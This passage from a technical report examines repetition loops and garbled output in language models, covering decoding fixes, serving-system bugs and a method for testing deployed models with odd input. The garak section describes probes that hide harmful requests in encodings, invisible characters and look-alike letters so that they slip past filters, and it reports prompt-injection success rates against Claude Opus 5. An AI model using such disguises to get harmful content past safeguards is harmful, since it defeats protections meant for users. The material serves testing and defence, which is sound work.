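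However, many answers remained incomplete after the loops stopped. With DRY and the count, Qwen3-4B still failed to finish reasoning within 3,000 tokens in about a third of cases. On average, it produced 38% of the requested items, compared with 34% under its recommended settings. Some of these answers may only have needed more tokens, but another failure had evidently replaced many of the loops.

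### Removing repeated text from the attention cache

*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) introduces a method of the same name that changes which earlier text the model can use, without changing the scores. A Transformer stores two lists of numbers for each token it has read: a key, which helps determine how much attention the token gets, and a value, which holds the information that attention passes on. It keeps these in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them at each step.

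When memory is limited, some systems keep only the entries that have received the most attention. Xu and colleagues argue that this can strengthen a loop. As the model repeats itself, some parts of its attention concentrate on the end of the answer. The system then keeps the repeated text and discards other material, which may include what the model needs to continue.

LoopGuard monitors recent output for three warning signs: few distinct tokens, text that compresses unusually well, and a long run of tokens that the model gave a probability close to 1. If enough of these appear together, LoopGuard checks whether the output no longer contains new material or whether its ending keeps repeating. This second check keeps it from reacting to short, harmless repetition.

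It then deletes most of the cache. It keeps the opening tokens (which usually contain the instructions), an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and some recent tokens from outside the repeated part. It keeps even less of the recent text if the loop soon returns. The user still sees the text the model has already repeated, but the model can no longer attend to most of it.

Xu and colleagues report that LoopGuard reduced the share of looping answers by more than 90 percentage points on LoopBench, a benchmark they built for the purpose, so more than 90% of the answers must have looped without it. Some of the prompts ask for strict JSON from long, noisy news articles, and others tell the model to repeatedly draft, correct and expand a text. The models also used greedy decoding, which favours loops. The benchmark is useful for testing whether an intervention can break a strong loop, but the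 reduction does not predict the benefit in ordinary use. An answer counts as looping only if it comes within 20 tokens of the 2,500-token limit, so loops that end earlier are not counted.

LoopGuard acts closer to the cause than a penalty does, because it removes the text that the model is copying. It does not address whatever started the loop, and deleting older entries could remove a fact the answer needs. It would probably never activate during fluent unrelated text, which uses varied words. In the Cursor video case, the application may have dropped the user's request before the model ran, and LoopGuard cannot restore a missing request.

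### Changing one neuron, or a thousand

The most invasive intervention changes the model permanently. Lazaridis and colleagues worked with four versions of Gemma 4 that often looped when asked for long lists. When asked for all 88 constellations, the smallest version, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41.

The researchers looked for neurons that supported these loops. A neuron is a small unit in the network that responds to certain patterns and adds to the model's internal state. They estimated how much each neuron in a chosen layer raised or lowered the probability of the next token in a loop, then changed the most promising ones and had the model write complete answers. They could switch off a neuron's contribution, strengthen it, or reverse its sign so that it counteracted the loop. In the 26-billion-parameter version, each layer contains many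 subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the researchers switched off experts instead.

The edits were chosen using 128 answers per model, and each edit was then tested on 96 new answers. The numbers of loops before and after each edit are given below.

| Model | Edit | Loops in the 128 answers used for selection | Loops in 96 new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
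| E2B | One neuron reversed | 13 → 0 | 6 → 4 |
| E2B | One neuron reversed, one strengthened | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | Three neurons switched off | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | Three experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons switched off | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

The single-neuron edit looked perfect on the prompts used to find it but did much worse on new answers, preventing five loops and causing three others. Both edits to E2B also reduced the number of new answers that ended by themselves from 90 to 81. The results for E4B and 31B are stronger. On E4B, the chosen edit beat all five random edits of the same size, whether or not the model reasoned before answering. On 26B, random edits did about as well as the chosen one.

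It is unclear how widely the edits would work. Every loop in the new answers came from a reworded version of a prompt used for selection. Two new requests, for American states and chemical elements, produced no loops even without an edit, so they could not test whether the edits stop loops. The ranking of neurons also varied greatly from one loop to another, which suggests that no single "loop neuron" can be repaired. The edits caused no statistically detectable loss on general benchmarks, although tests of this size could miss a small one.

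Lazaridis and colleagues found a more basic limit when they let the two larger models write longer answers, up to 8,000 tokens, on three difficult lists. They sorted 48 answers from each version.

| Model | Exact loops to the limit | Endless self-correction | Ended normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 6 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, original | 24 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 10 | 26 | 10 |

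The other answers were lists in which many entries had become identical. The edited models produced far fewer exact loops, but fewer of their answers ended normally. Many answers kept returning to a fact the model could not supply, such as the title of a television episode, and included differently worded statements about starting again. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the underlying problem is the missing fact, which no edit against repetition can supply. On the original 26B model, a simple repetition penalty of 1.15 raised the number of normal endings from 14 to 29, so it worked better than the edits by this measure.

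Retraining can have the same result. Antidoom, a method from the company Liquid AI, trains a model to prefer other tokens at the points where loops begin. Lazaridis and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5-4B. Before the training, 181 of 400 answers looped. Afterwards none did, but 113 of those 181 still ran to the length limit. Training for longer brought some loops back and sharply lowered most benchmark scores. Antidoom did not improve Gemma 4 E4B, for which they had far fewer training examples.

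The edits made answers that never settle on a fact more common, and those answers are the closest these experiments come to long text without exact repetition. Fluent unrelated text would be even harder to correct this way, because it has no repeated token from which to start the search for neurons. A single line in the system prompt did more about the unrequested documents that Claude Opus 5 wrote after three dashes than any of these methods could be expected to do.

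## Incoherent output caused by the serving system

Sampling rules and model edits can help only if the computers running the model calculate correctly. When they don't, an ordinary question can produce the same loops, nonsense and stray characters that odd input has produced. These faults are hard to recognise from outside because the service reports no error and returns the output as it would a normal answer.

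### ChatGPT's nonsense answers, February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT answered simple questions with paragraphs of nonsense. According to Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024), the questions included what a computer is and how to make a sun-dried tomato. Some answers switched between languages such as Spanish and Latin or used words that don't exist. One recommended a jazz album and then repeated "Happy listening" more than a dozen times. Asked for a fun fact about a basketball team, ChatGPT described the players as "heroes with laugh lines that seep those dashing medleys" and continued in that style. One user said that answers started well and then went wrong.

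The timeline comes from OpenAI's incident report, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024). OpenAI announced an investigation at 23:40 UTC (6:40 p.m. Eastern Time, according to Gizmodo) and said seven minutes later that it had identified the problem. At 07:14 the next morning, it said ChatGPT was operating normally. It published an explanation the following night but did not say how many conversations the fault had affected.

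OpenAI blamed a bug introduced by an optimisation. It explained that the model, which represents tokens as numbers, had chosen slightly wrong numbers. In more technical terms, it wrote that inference kernels, the small programs that do the network's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), had produced incorrect results in certain GPU configurations.

This leaves open which calculation failed. Neighbouring token numbers usually stand for unrelated pieces of text, so shifting the numbers after the model had chosen its tokens would probably have produced a jumble of fragments. The answers often stayed grammatical and close to the subject, which is more consistent with errors in the scores used to choose each token. Some people suspected that OpenAI had raised the temperature, though Popular Science could not verify this. A high temperature also makes unlikely words more common, but it usually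 reduces repetition, so it does not explain the "Happy listening" loop well.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such faults in much more detail. The faults overlapped, and users' reports were contradictory. The dates below are for Anthropic's own service.

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
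| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix deployed from 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25–28 August | Not published |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September | Not published |
| Error in finding the most probable tokens | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku and 12 September for Opus | Not published |

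The routing fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a new context window of 1 million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company distributed traffic made this far more common. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had persistent trouble while others noticed nothing. Anthropic did not explain why the wrong servers gave worse answers.

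The corrupted output looked more like the effects of odd input. A misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, AI chips designed by Google, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Someone who asked a question in English might find the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. A stray foreign character in an answer therefore does not prove that the question contained unusual tokens.

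The error in finding the most probable tokens took longer to understand. Anthropic uses nucleus sampling with a threshold of typically 0.99 or 0.999, so the system must sort the candidate tokens by probability before choosing each one. The model is spread over many chips, which makes sorting slow. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate search that could make mistakes among the least probable tokens, where mistakes should hardly matter. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made the search return completely wrong results and omit the most probable token.

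A workaround had hidden this bug since December 2024, when Anthropic's engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally vanished at a temperature of 0. They traced that problem to a mismatch between two number formats of different precision. Between one half and 1, the less precise format can store only multiples of 1/256, so it would round a hypothetical probability of 0.6703 to 0.6719. If one part of the program used the rounded value as the minimum for keeping a token and another part compared it with the exact value, the most probable token would be removed. In August, the engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the bug in the search.

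Losing the most probable token can change an answer's length as well as its meaning. In the earlier example, losing the full stop after "Yes, 3 is lower than 5" would raise the comma's probability from 24% to 73%, and the sentence would probably continue. At the end of a finished answer, the most probable token should be the end-of-turn token, so losing it would force the model to write more. Anthropic did not report unusually long answers, so this is only a possible consequence.

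The compiler bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together, so whether one user's answer failed could depend on how many other requests arrived at the same time. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. The bug also changed when engineers turned on debugging tools.

### Why evaluations missed the faults

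Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It gave several reasons why these checks did not catch the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark may still count the answer as correct. The evaluations were noisy, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints increased on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the change in traffic.

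A benchmark can easily miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. About eight requests would go to the wrong server. Even if all eight answers were wrong, the score would fall by about 0.6 points, while choosing a different 1,000 questions would typically shift the score by about 1.3 points. A benchmark run on separate test servers would miss a routing fault entirely. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

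Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status notice, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the routing fault began. OpenAI had identified its bug within minutes of announcing an investigation, probably because the nonsense was obvious and had started suddenly.

### How one wrong token affects the rest of an answer

Suppose a model asked "Is 3 lower than 5?" has written "Yes, 3 is". A fault then raises the score of "not", and the service picks it. That word is now part of the input, so the model has to continue from "Yes, 3 is not" even if every later calculation is correct. It may correct itself, or it may finish the false sentence and invent a reason for it, which also becomes part of the input.

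A Thai greeting in the same place would look stranger but might do less harm, because the model could treat it as an interruption and resume the sentence. A wrong word that fits the grammar is harder to detect from the text alone.

In *Ekka*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a real example from vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. They asked Gemma 3 for the price of an order that included two sandwiches for $15, crisps for $3 and biscuits for $2. A reference program running the same model added these to get $20, then added a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip to get the correct total of $29. Under vLLM, the model wrote the three amounts correctly, but then added 15 + 15 + 15 to get 45. It calculated a delivery fee of $9, which is 20% of $45, and gave a total of $100.

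The fee followed correctly from an earlier mistake, but the total should then have been 45 + 9 + 5 = 59, so the system must have made another mistake at the end. The cause, which developers took three months to find, was a wrong setting that restricted every layer of the network to recent text, when one layer in six should have had access to earlier text. The setting affected the whole calculation, so new errors could appear at any point while old ones spread.

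Long answers are more exposed to faults of this kind. If a fault independently changes each token with probability e, the chance that an answer of n tokens contains at least one change is

1 − (1 − e)^n

With e at 0.1%, the formula gives 39% for an answer of 500 tokens and over 99% for one of 5,000. Real faults may cluster, and many changed tokens do no harm, so the formula does not give the share of bad answers. It helps explain why a system can pass a short test but fail in long conversations.

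### Damaged memory under heavy load

A fault can also damage what the model has stored about earlier text. In 2026, users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex coding tasks. *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, a summary of the company's technical post, describes weeks of investigation. Engineers could not reproduce the failures in a standard setup. When they imitated the live service and raised the load, the failures appeared in only 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests.

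Zhipu's serving system processes prompts and writes answers in separate stages, passing KV cache data from the first to the second. When a request ended early, the writing stage could reassign that request's cache space to a new request while the old request's data was still arriving. The late data could overwrite the new request's cache, and the model would continue from a damaged record of the conversation, although the user had sent nothing unusual. In another fault, the system could start using stored cache data before the data had finished loading.

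Such a mix-up could in principle put one user's material into another user's answer, but Zhipu reported garbled or repetitive text, not readable passages from other requests.

Zhipu found that it could detect bad output by monitoring speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a fast method propose several tokens for the main model to accept or reject. Garbled text coincided with few accepted tokens and repetition with an unusually high number, presumably because repeated text is easy to guess. Zhipu now stops an answer of more than 128 tokens if the accepted length falls below 1.4, and it also stops one if the acceptance rate exceeds 96%. These checks don't depend on what caused the bad output, so they would probably also catch some loops caused by unusual input.

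The repair made the two stages confirm that no data was still on its way before reusing the cache. This reduced failures from over 0.001% of requests to below 0.0003%. Both figures are much lower than the rate in the overload test, presumably because they cover ordinary traffic. Even so, before the repair, more than 1,000 of every 100 million calls would have failed, and Zhipu handles hundreds of millions of coding calls a day.

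LMSYS Org's *SGLang v0.5.12.post1 is live* (2026), a release note for another serving program, lists a fix for garbled text that DeepSeek V4-Pro produced on two types of Nvidia processor. Gardin's *One token to corrupt them all* describes how vLLM's scheduling and cache management corrupted the stored state of a small model from AI21 Labs. The model then wrote gibberish with high confidence, so high token probabilities do not prove that a system is working.

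A software fault can also cause a complete repetition loop. In *test: strengthen GDN coherence check*, a developer of a small program for running models reports that Qwen3.5 settled on one repeated token within three to eight steps. The old automatic test accepted any answer longer than five characters, including "my my my my my". The new test prompts the model for a paragraph about Jupiter and requires at least 30% of the words to be different.

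### Telling a serving fault from an effect of the input

The tests below rely on keeping either the input or the serving system the same while changing the other.

| Test | Result if the input is the cause | Result if the serving system is the cause | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the input again hours later, in a new chat | Similar failure rate | Failure rate often changes | Any user |
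| Send it to the same model at another provider | Similar failure rate | Failures mostly affect one provider | Any user, if another provider offers the model |
| Alternate it with ordinary text of the same length | Ordinary text works | Ordinary text fails too | Any user |
| Compare token probabilities with a reference implementation | Differences no larger than rounding | Larger differences | The operator; outsiders only for open models |
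| Sort failures by server, chip and software version | No pattern | Failures cluster | The operator |

Repeating a request once shows little, because sampling changes the answer and many faults are rare. It takes about 373 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, and about 7,500 for one that affects 4 in 10,000. An outside user can therefore test for a frequent failure but is unlikely to reproduce a rare one like GLM-5's.

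Comparing providers would have helped identify serving faults in 2025. Anthropic's output corruption and compiler bug did not affect Claude on other companies' platforms. Misrouting did, but it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Agreement between providers is weaker evidence against a serving fault if they use the same serving software. This limitation also applies to the tests that gave Claude Opus 5 three dashes on two services.

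When ordinary text is used as a comparison for unusual input, it needs to be about as long, because some serving faults occur mainly with long inputs or under heavy load. A server that produces incoherent output for a pasted binary file might do the same for a long novel.

Comparing probabilities can locate the error. Both systems must receive the same text at every step, because once their answers differ, their later predictions are no longer comparable. Small differences are normal, since computers round numbers in different ways. Gu and colleagues therefore divide the tested system's error by the error that rounding causes in the reference. For example, if the precise value is 10.00, the rounded reference gives 10.02, and the tested system gives 10.50, the ratio is 0.50/0.02, or 25. In their tests, the ratio stayed well below 1.5 for correct components and ranged from 3.1 to 1,093 for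 faulty ones.

They automated this comparison for the network's intermediate results and looked for the earliest component with a persistently high ratio. The method lists up to three suspects. On 17 known bugs in vLLM and SGLang, a single attempt was correct 80% of the time, at a cost of under $30 per case. The method needs a prompt that reproduces the error, so it would be hard to use on a fault that appears in a few requests per 10,000.

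An outsider has no correct copy of a closed model to compare it with. Some services report the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so a user can at least check whether these change from one day to the next. Recording the exact input, time and request identifier as well lets the operator look up which server handled the request. It helps to send the input directly to the model where possible, because an application can add a wrong summary before the model reads anything.

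## How to test a deployed model with odd inputs

To measure how often a deployed model fails on odd input, a tester needs many runs, ordinary messages for comparison and a definition of failure chosen in advance. Existing tools supply plenty of odd messages, but most of these tools are designed to find security problems, and some would pass a model that answered with pages of nonsense.

### What garak sends and how it scores the answers

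garak is an open-source scanner for language models, maintained by NVIDIA and outside contributors. As the garak reference documentation explains, its probes send prompts that simulate attacks, and its detectors judge the answers. Five kinds of probe use input like that in the earlier incidents.

| Probe | What it sends | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | A request to repeat a rare string, in six wordings | The string is missing from the answer |
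| Unusual characters | Harmful requests altered with invisible characters, look-alike letters, reordering or deletions | The model does not refuse |
| Encodings | Text in base64, hexadecimal, Morse code and other forms | The answer contains the decoded text |
| Repeated word | "poem", "company", "book" or "a", many times over | The answer adds other content to the repetition |
| Repeated token | "Repeat this word forever:" and, by default, 1,024 repetitions | More than 2,000 characters, a repeated pattern or fake-looking citations |

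Garak's encoding probes check whether an attacker can get forbidden text past a filter by disguising it. A model fails if its answer contains the decoded text, so a long incoherent answer without that text passes. The probe for unusual characters also misses incoherent output, because garak checks only whether the model refused. Microsoft's testing tool PyRIT includes encoding tests modelled on garak's, and Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* describes them as checking whether encoded prompts can trick a model into producing harmful content.

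The glitch-token probe is closer to the subject, but garak leaves it off by default. Its strings, including the control characters, come from the list that Rumbelow and Watkins published in 2023. A current model with a different tokeniser may split " SolidGoldMagikarp" into ordinary pieces, so a pass is not evidence of how that model handles its own undertrained tokens. For an open model, a tester can first search the vocabulary for such tokens with Land and Bartolo's method or with the gradient-based search that Wu, Gao and colleagues describe in *GlitchMiner*. The scoring also needs work because garak looks only for the string, so an answer that repeats it correctly and then loops for 10,000 tokens would pass.

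A model can do well on one of the two repetition probes and badly on the other. AVID (2026), a public database of AI flaws, lists results for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, as run by the provider Together AI. The model passed only 54 of 256 attempts on the repeated-token probe but all 36 on the repeated-word probe, and none of those 36 answers counted as a refusal.

One explanation is that the model did as it was told. An answer that only repeats the word passes the repeated-word probe. In the other probe, garak searches for a passage of 10 to 100 characters that occurs at least three times in a row, so repeating "dog" about ten times is enough to fail. Because the prompt asked for endless repetition, this detector can't distinguish obedience from malfunction. Telling them apart would require the model's answers, which the AVID entries don't include.

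The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. On the repeated-token probe, AVID gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b 254 passes out of 256 and Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct 174. The gap is far too large to be chance, but a model may score well because it gives a short refusal rather than because it is more stable.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* that models asked to repeat a single word often write unrelated text instead. They link the failure to attention sinks, a pattern in which the first token of a text receives far more attention than the others. To find this failure, a tester should score unrelated text separately from repetition, as garak's repeated-word probe does.

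### Awkward strings and behavioural tests

Software testers collected difficult input long before chat models existed. The Big List of Naughty Strings, a public file started by the programmer Max Woolf, contains strings that often break programs. They include an empty string, words such as "null" that software may misread, invisible characters, letters with many stacked accents, and fragments of code. The project asks contributors not to add very long strings or the null character (byte 00), because these make the file hard to read and edit. Binary files contain many null characters, so someone testing a language model has to add them separately.

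The list supplies inputs but no correct answers. In ordinary software, a crash or a corrupted record is clearly a failure, whereas a chat model nearly always returns some text, and somebody has to decide beforehand what a good reply would be. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to do this in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a method called CheckList. It has three types of test, and each can be adapted to odd input:

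- A minimum functionality test has a known correct result. After a message of three dashes, the model should ask what the user wants.
- An invariance test changes something that should not matter. The answer to a question about refunds should stay the same when a line of control characters follows it.
- A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding a clear question under a block of base64 should make the model less likely to ask for clarification.

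The invariance test is especially useful because it does not require a single correct answer. The tester only has to compare the replies to the clean and altered messages. Because models vary their wording from run to run, the tester has to compare what the replies mean. The tester also needs pairs of replies to the same clean message to see how much replies differ when the input has not changed.

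### What developers publish

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a user sends "hi" over and over. In one-off trials, Claude Sonnet 3.5 said it would stop responding and then wrote "[No response]". Claude Opus 4 offered a fun fact for each number in the count, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies.

Anthropic first ran the test at scale on Mythos Preview. For about seven turns, the model remarked on the repetition. It then usually settled on a theme, such as a serial story, and expanded it over 50 to 100 turns before its replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi". The stories were coherent but unrequested. The card does not give the number of conversations or the share that followed this pattern, so another tester cannot compare a new model with these results.

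In a second experiment in the card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model between two copies of the same model. Each conversation lasted 30 turns and opened with an instruction to act freely. The conversations ended in exchanges of single emojis 66% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 57% of the time for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation would not end. Some conversations between earlier models ended in messages of blank space.

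Every message in a loop of this kind is short and ends normally, so a test that examines one answer at a time would miss the loop, and a limit on answer length would not stop it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no heading in its table of contents for empty, repeated or garbled messages. It was published three days before users began posting the strange answers to dashes. The alignment tests involved tens of thousands of targeted transcripts but concentrated on deception, misuse and similar dangers. People who tried the model before release reported loops in which it kept reconsidering its answer, especially at higher effort settings, and occasional "glitchy" passages, often with a temporary change of language. The card gives no rate for either problem.

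The card also discusses prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic notes that testing with a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security, because a model may resist those and still fail on new ones. Fixed lists of odd strings have the same problem. Once developers train a model to handle `---`, a test has to include other messages that look like the beginning of a document.

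### Choosing messages and controls

A company that runs a help-desk assistant on a commercial model may want to know how the assistant handles damaged or meaningless messages. The company could test six types of input, each with a control that differs from it in as few ways as possible.

| Input family | Test message | Matched control |
|---|---|---|
| Random bytes as text | 4,000 random bytes, decoded with replacement | Ordinary prose with the same number of tokens |
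| Base64 | Base64 of random bytes | Base64 of a readable paragraph of the same length |
| Control characters | A refund question with 50 control characters inserted | The same question with 50 commas in the same places |
| Lone markup | `---` or `##` | `--` or `hi` |
| Undertrained tokens | A question about a string that this model's training hardly touched | The same question about an invented word made of common tokens |
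| Empty message | Nothing, a space or a line break | `hi` |

The control for random bytes matters most because it separates the effect of length from the effect of strangeness. The company should also send each block of bytes or base64 both alone and with a clear question, such as "What kind of file is this?" If a model fails only without the question, the cause is probably the missing request.

Testing a model on both base64-encoded text and random bytes helps to separate its reaction to the encoding from its reaction to meaningless content. With encoded text, the model may be able to guess. In a comment on *Base64Bench*, a reader discussed an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 made some sense of corrupted base64, and suggested that the model might be matching fragments to known words, which it could not do with random bytes.

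The company then has to check that the messages reach the model unchanged. An interface may reject an empty message, remove control characters or replace invalid bytes. Many services return the number of input tokens, which should be close to what the tester expects. If adding 50 control characters does not change this number, something probably removed them. Tests through the finished application show whether its file-type checks work, but only direct calls to the model show how it responds to a given text.

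### Settings that interact

The four settings most worth varying are the system prompt, the temperature, reasoning and the provider. Changing them one at a time saves money but can miss a combined effect. In the three-dash tests of Claude Opus 5, reasoning helped only with a system prompt, so a tester who tried reasoning only without a system prompt would have concluded that it was useless.

Testing every combination of settings is expensive. The six families and their controls make 12 groups of messages, so at 300 runs per group, one combination takes 3,600 calls. Two options for each of the four settings make 16 combinations, or 57,600 calls. At Opus 5's output price and with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an answer costs at most 20 cents. Not counting input, one combination therefore costs at most $720, and all 16 cost at most $11,520.

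A plan that uses fewer calls has two stages. The company first makes 24 calls for each group and combination, 4,608 in all. A failure that occurs in 10% of calls has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 24. The company then makes the larger number of calls for the settings it uses and any combination that looked bad. It should count only the second-stage calls, because groups that look bad in a small sample often do so partly by chance.

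The order of the calls also matters. If the company sent all the controls on Monday and all the random bytes on Tuesday, a server fault on Tuesday would look like an effect of the bytes. Sending the messages in random order spreads such a fault over both groups and makes the tests for serving faults easier to interpret.

The limit of 8,000 tokens is a compromise. A limit of a few hundred would have hidden most of the loops in Kwon and Zou's experiment with near-empty prompts. A higher limit catches more of the loops that start late, but uses more tokens on each answer that never stops.

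### Scoring the answers

A single label of "good" or "bad" would combine failures that have different causes and remedies. The company should record at least four outcomes separately, since one answer can show several of them:

- Length limit reached. Services usually report why an answer ended, so a program can count this without reading the text.
- Loop. A program can look for repeated passages, but the tester has to publish the rule. A rule that counts only answers that reach the length limit, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, misses loops that the model eventually leaves.
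- Unrelated content. A person or another model has to compare the answer with the message.
- Suitable request for clarification. This is the right result for `---` or an empty message, but a poor one for a clear question with a few stray characters in it.

The tester should give refusals and technical errors their own labels. Anthropic's service blocked some of the calls in the three-dash study, and counting those as successes would make the model look more reliable than it was. The tester should also save the number of output tokens billed, because the service may show much less of a blocked answer than the model wrote.

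Whoever judges whether an answer contains unrelated content should not be told which group the answer came from, though the answer itself may reveal it. A judge who knows that the message was random bytes may be quicker to call the answer incoherent. If another model does the judging, a person should check a random sample that includes answers the model passed, because checking only the failures it reported would not reveal the ones it missed.

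### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the assistant has a true failure rate p and its answers are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen no failures can rule out, at 95% confidence, every rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Claude Opus 5 with the one-line system prompt had no failures in 24 runs, which shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 11.7%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure. Halving the target rate roughly doubles the number of runs needed, and a single failure raises that number by more than half.

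| Rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The tester has to choose a row and column before starting. Suppose a company plans 299 runs, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 473 runs in the hope of seeing no more. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass this procedure 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

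Comparing two groups takes a similar number of runs. If a model fails on 5% of messages with control characters and 1% of the comparison messages, about 280 runs per group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the company makes 24 such comparisons where no real difference exists, there is about a 71% chance that at least one will look significant by accident. Choosing a few main comparisons in advance, or setting a stricter significance level, reduces that risk.

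These calculations assume independent runs, which repeated use of one message does not provide. Three hundred runs with the same string of random bytes measure the failure rate for that string. They say little about other files, since one string may fail often and another never. If the company uses m runs for each string, a common correction divides the total number of runs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ measures how similar results for the same string are, from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. With 30 strings, 10 runs each and ρ = 0.3, the 300 runs carry about as much information as 81 independent ones. If none of them failed, the possible rate would be 3.6% instead of 1%. For the same number of calls, many strings with a few runs each are therefore better evidence about odd input in general.

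Anthropic reports its prompt-injection tests by both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success, which would also suit tests with odd input. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with reasoning on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The successes, about 45 in all, were therefore confined to a third of the scenarios, which readers could not tell from the first figure alone.

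### Why the average length misleads

Testers often compare the mean number of output tokens, because services report token counts and nobody has to read the answers. But when most answers are short and a few reach the output limit, the mean depends almost entirely on those few.

Suppose an assistant answers 97% of odd messages with 50 tokens and runs to a limit of 32,000 tokens on the other 3%. Its true mean is about 1,009 tokens, although it never writes an answer of anything like that length. A sample of 24 calls would give one of these results:

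| Runaway answers in the sample | Chance | Mean length in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 50 |
| 1 | 36% | 1,381 |
| 2 | 13% | 2,713 |
| 3 or more | 3% | 4,044 or more |

Two testers could easily get mean lengths of 50 and 1,381 tokens from the same assistant on the same day, and one might attribute the difference to a change in the system prompt. The mean also depends on the output limit. If the company lowered the limit to 4,000 tokens, the true mean would fall to about 169, although runaway replies would be just as common.

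The share of answers that reach the length limit is a better measure of runaway output. The median, the middle value when the lengths are sorted, describes the typical answer, here 50 tokens. A tester can report both, along with the limit. The length of a cut-off answer is only a minimum, since the answer would have continued.

### Monitoring after release

Testing before release cannot include every file that customers will paste, and the model or its serving software can change later. Monitoring live traffic catches some of the problems that testing misses, and it also limits the cost of answers that do not stop.

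OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, includes Unbounded Consumption in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The term covers excessive use of computing that slows the service for others or leaves its owner with a large bill. Attackers can cause this deliberately, and a faulty file can cause it by accident. OWASP recommends limiting input size, the number of requests and the resources each request can use.

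garak tags its repeated-token probe as a denial-of-service test and as OWASP risk 4. That number comes from the older OWASP list, in which risk 4 was Model Denial of Service. In the 2025 list, risk 4 is data and model poisoning, and denial of service falls under risk 10, Unbounded Consumption. Readers who know only the 2025 list may therefore misread garak's label.

The cost is easy to estimate. If a share f of requests runs to a limit of L tokens and the rest average m tokens, the average request uses

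(1 − f)m + fL

With f at 1%, m at 500 and L at 32,000, the result is 815 tokens, so one runaway request in a hundred raises the output bill by 63%. A limit of 4,000 would reduce the increase to 7%, but it would also cut off any longer legitimate answer. An application should set its limit by the task, since a help desk rarely needs 4,000 tokens but a coding assistant often does.

Runaway answers also slow down other users' requests. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DharmaOCR*, using small models that transcribe scanned documents. Each answer takes up memory in proportion to its length, so one endless transcription leaves room for fewer simultaneous requests. In some cases, a single runaway request nearly doubled the processor time and cost of a set of requests, even without counting retries.

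They argue that every benchmark for such models should report the rate of degenerate output next to accuracy and cost. On their own benchmark, their two finished models had rates of 0.40% and 0.20%. Training with looping transcriptions as examples of what to avoid reduced the rate by up to 87.6%, depending on the model. The task is narrow and the company was evaluating its own product, but the measure would be just as useful for a chat service.

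A monitor can also stop a loop before it reaches the limit. Every few hundred tokens, a program checks whether the end of the answer repeats an earlier passage. A loose definition of a loop also catches harmless repetition, such as the rows of a table, so a cautious service could use a loose rule to flag answers for review and a strict one to stop them. Checks on speculative decoding, like Zhipu's, provide a second signal that does not depend on the wording of the answer.

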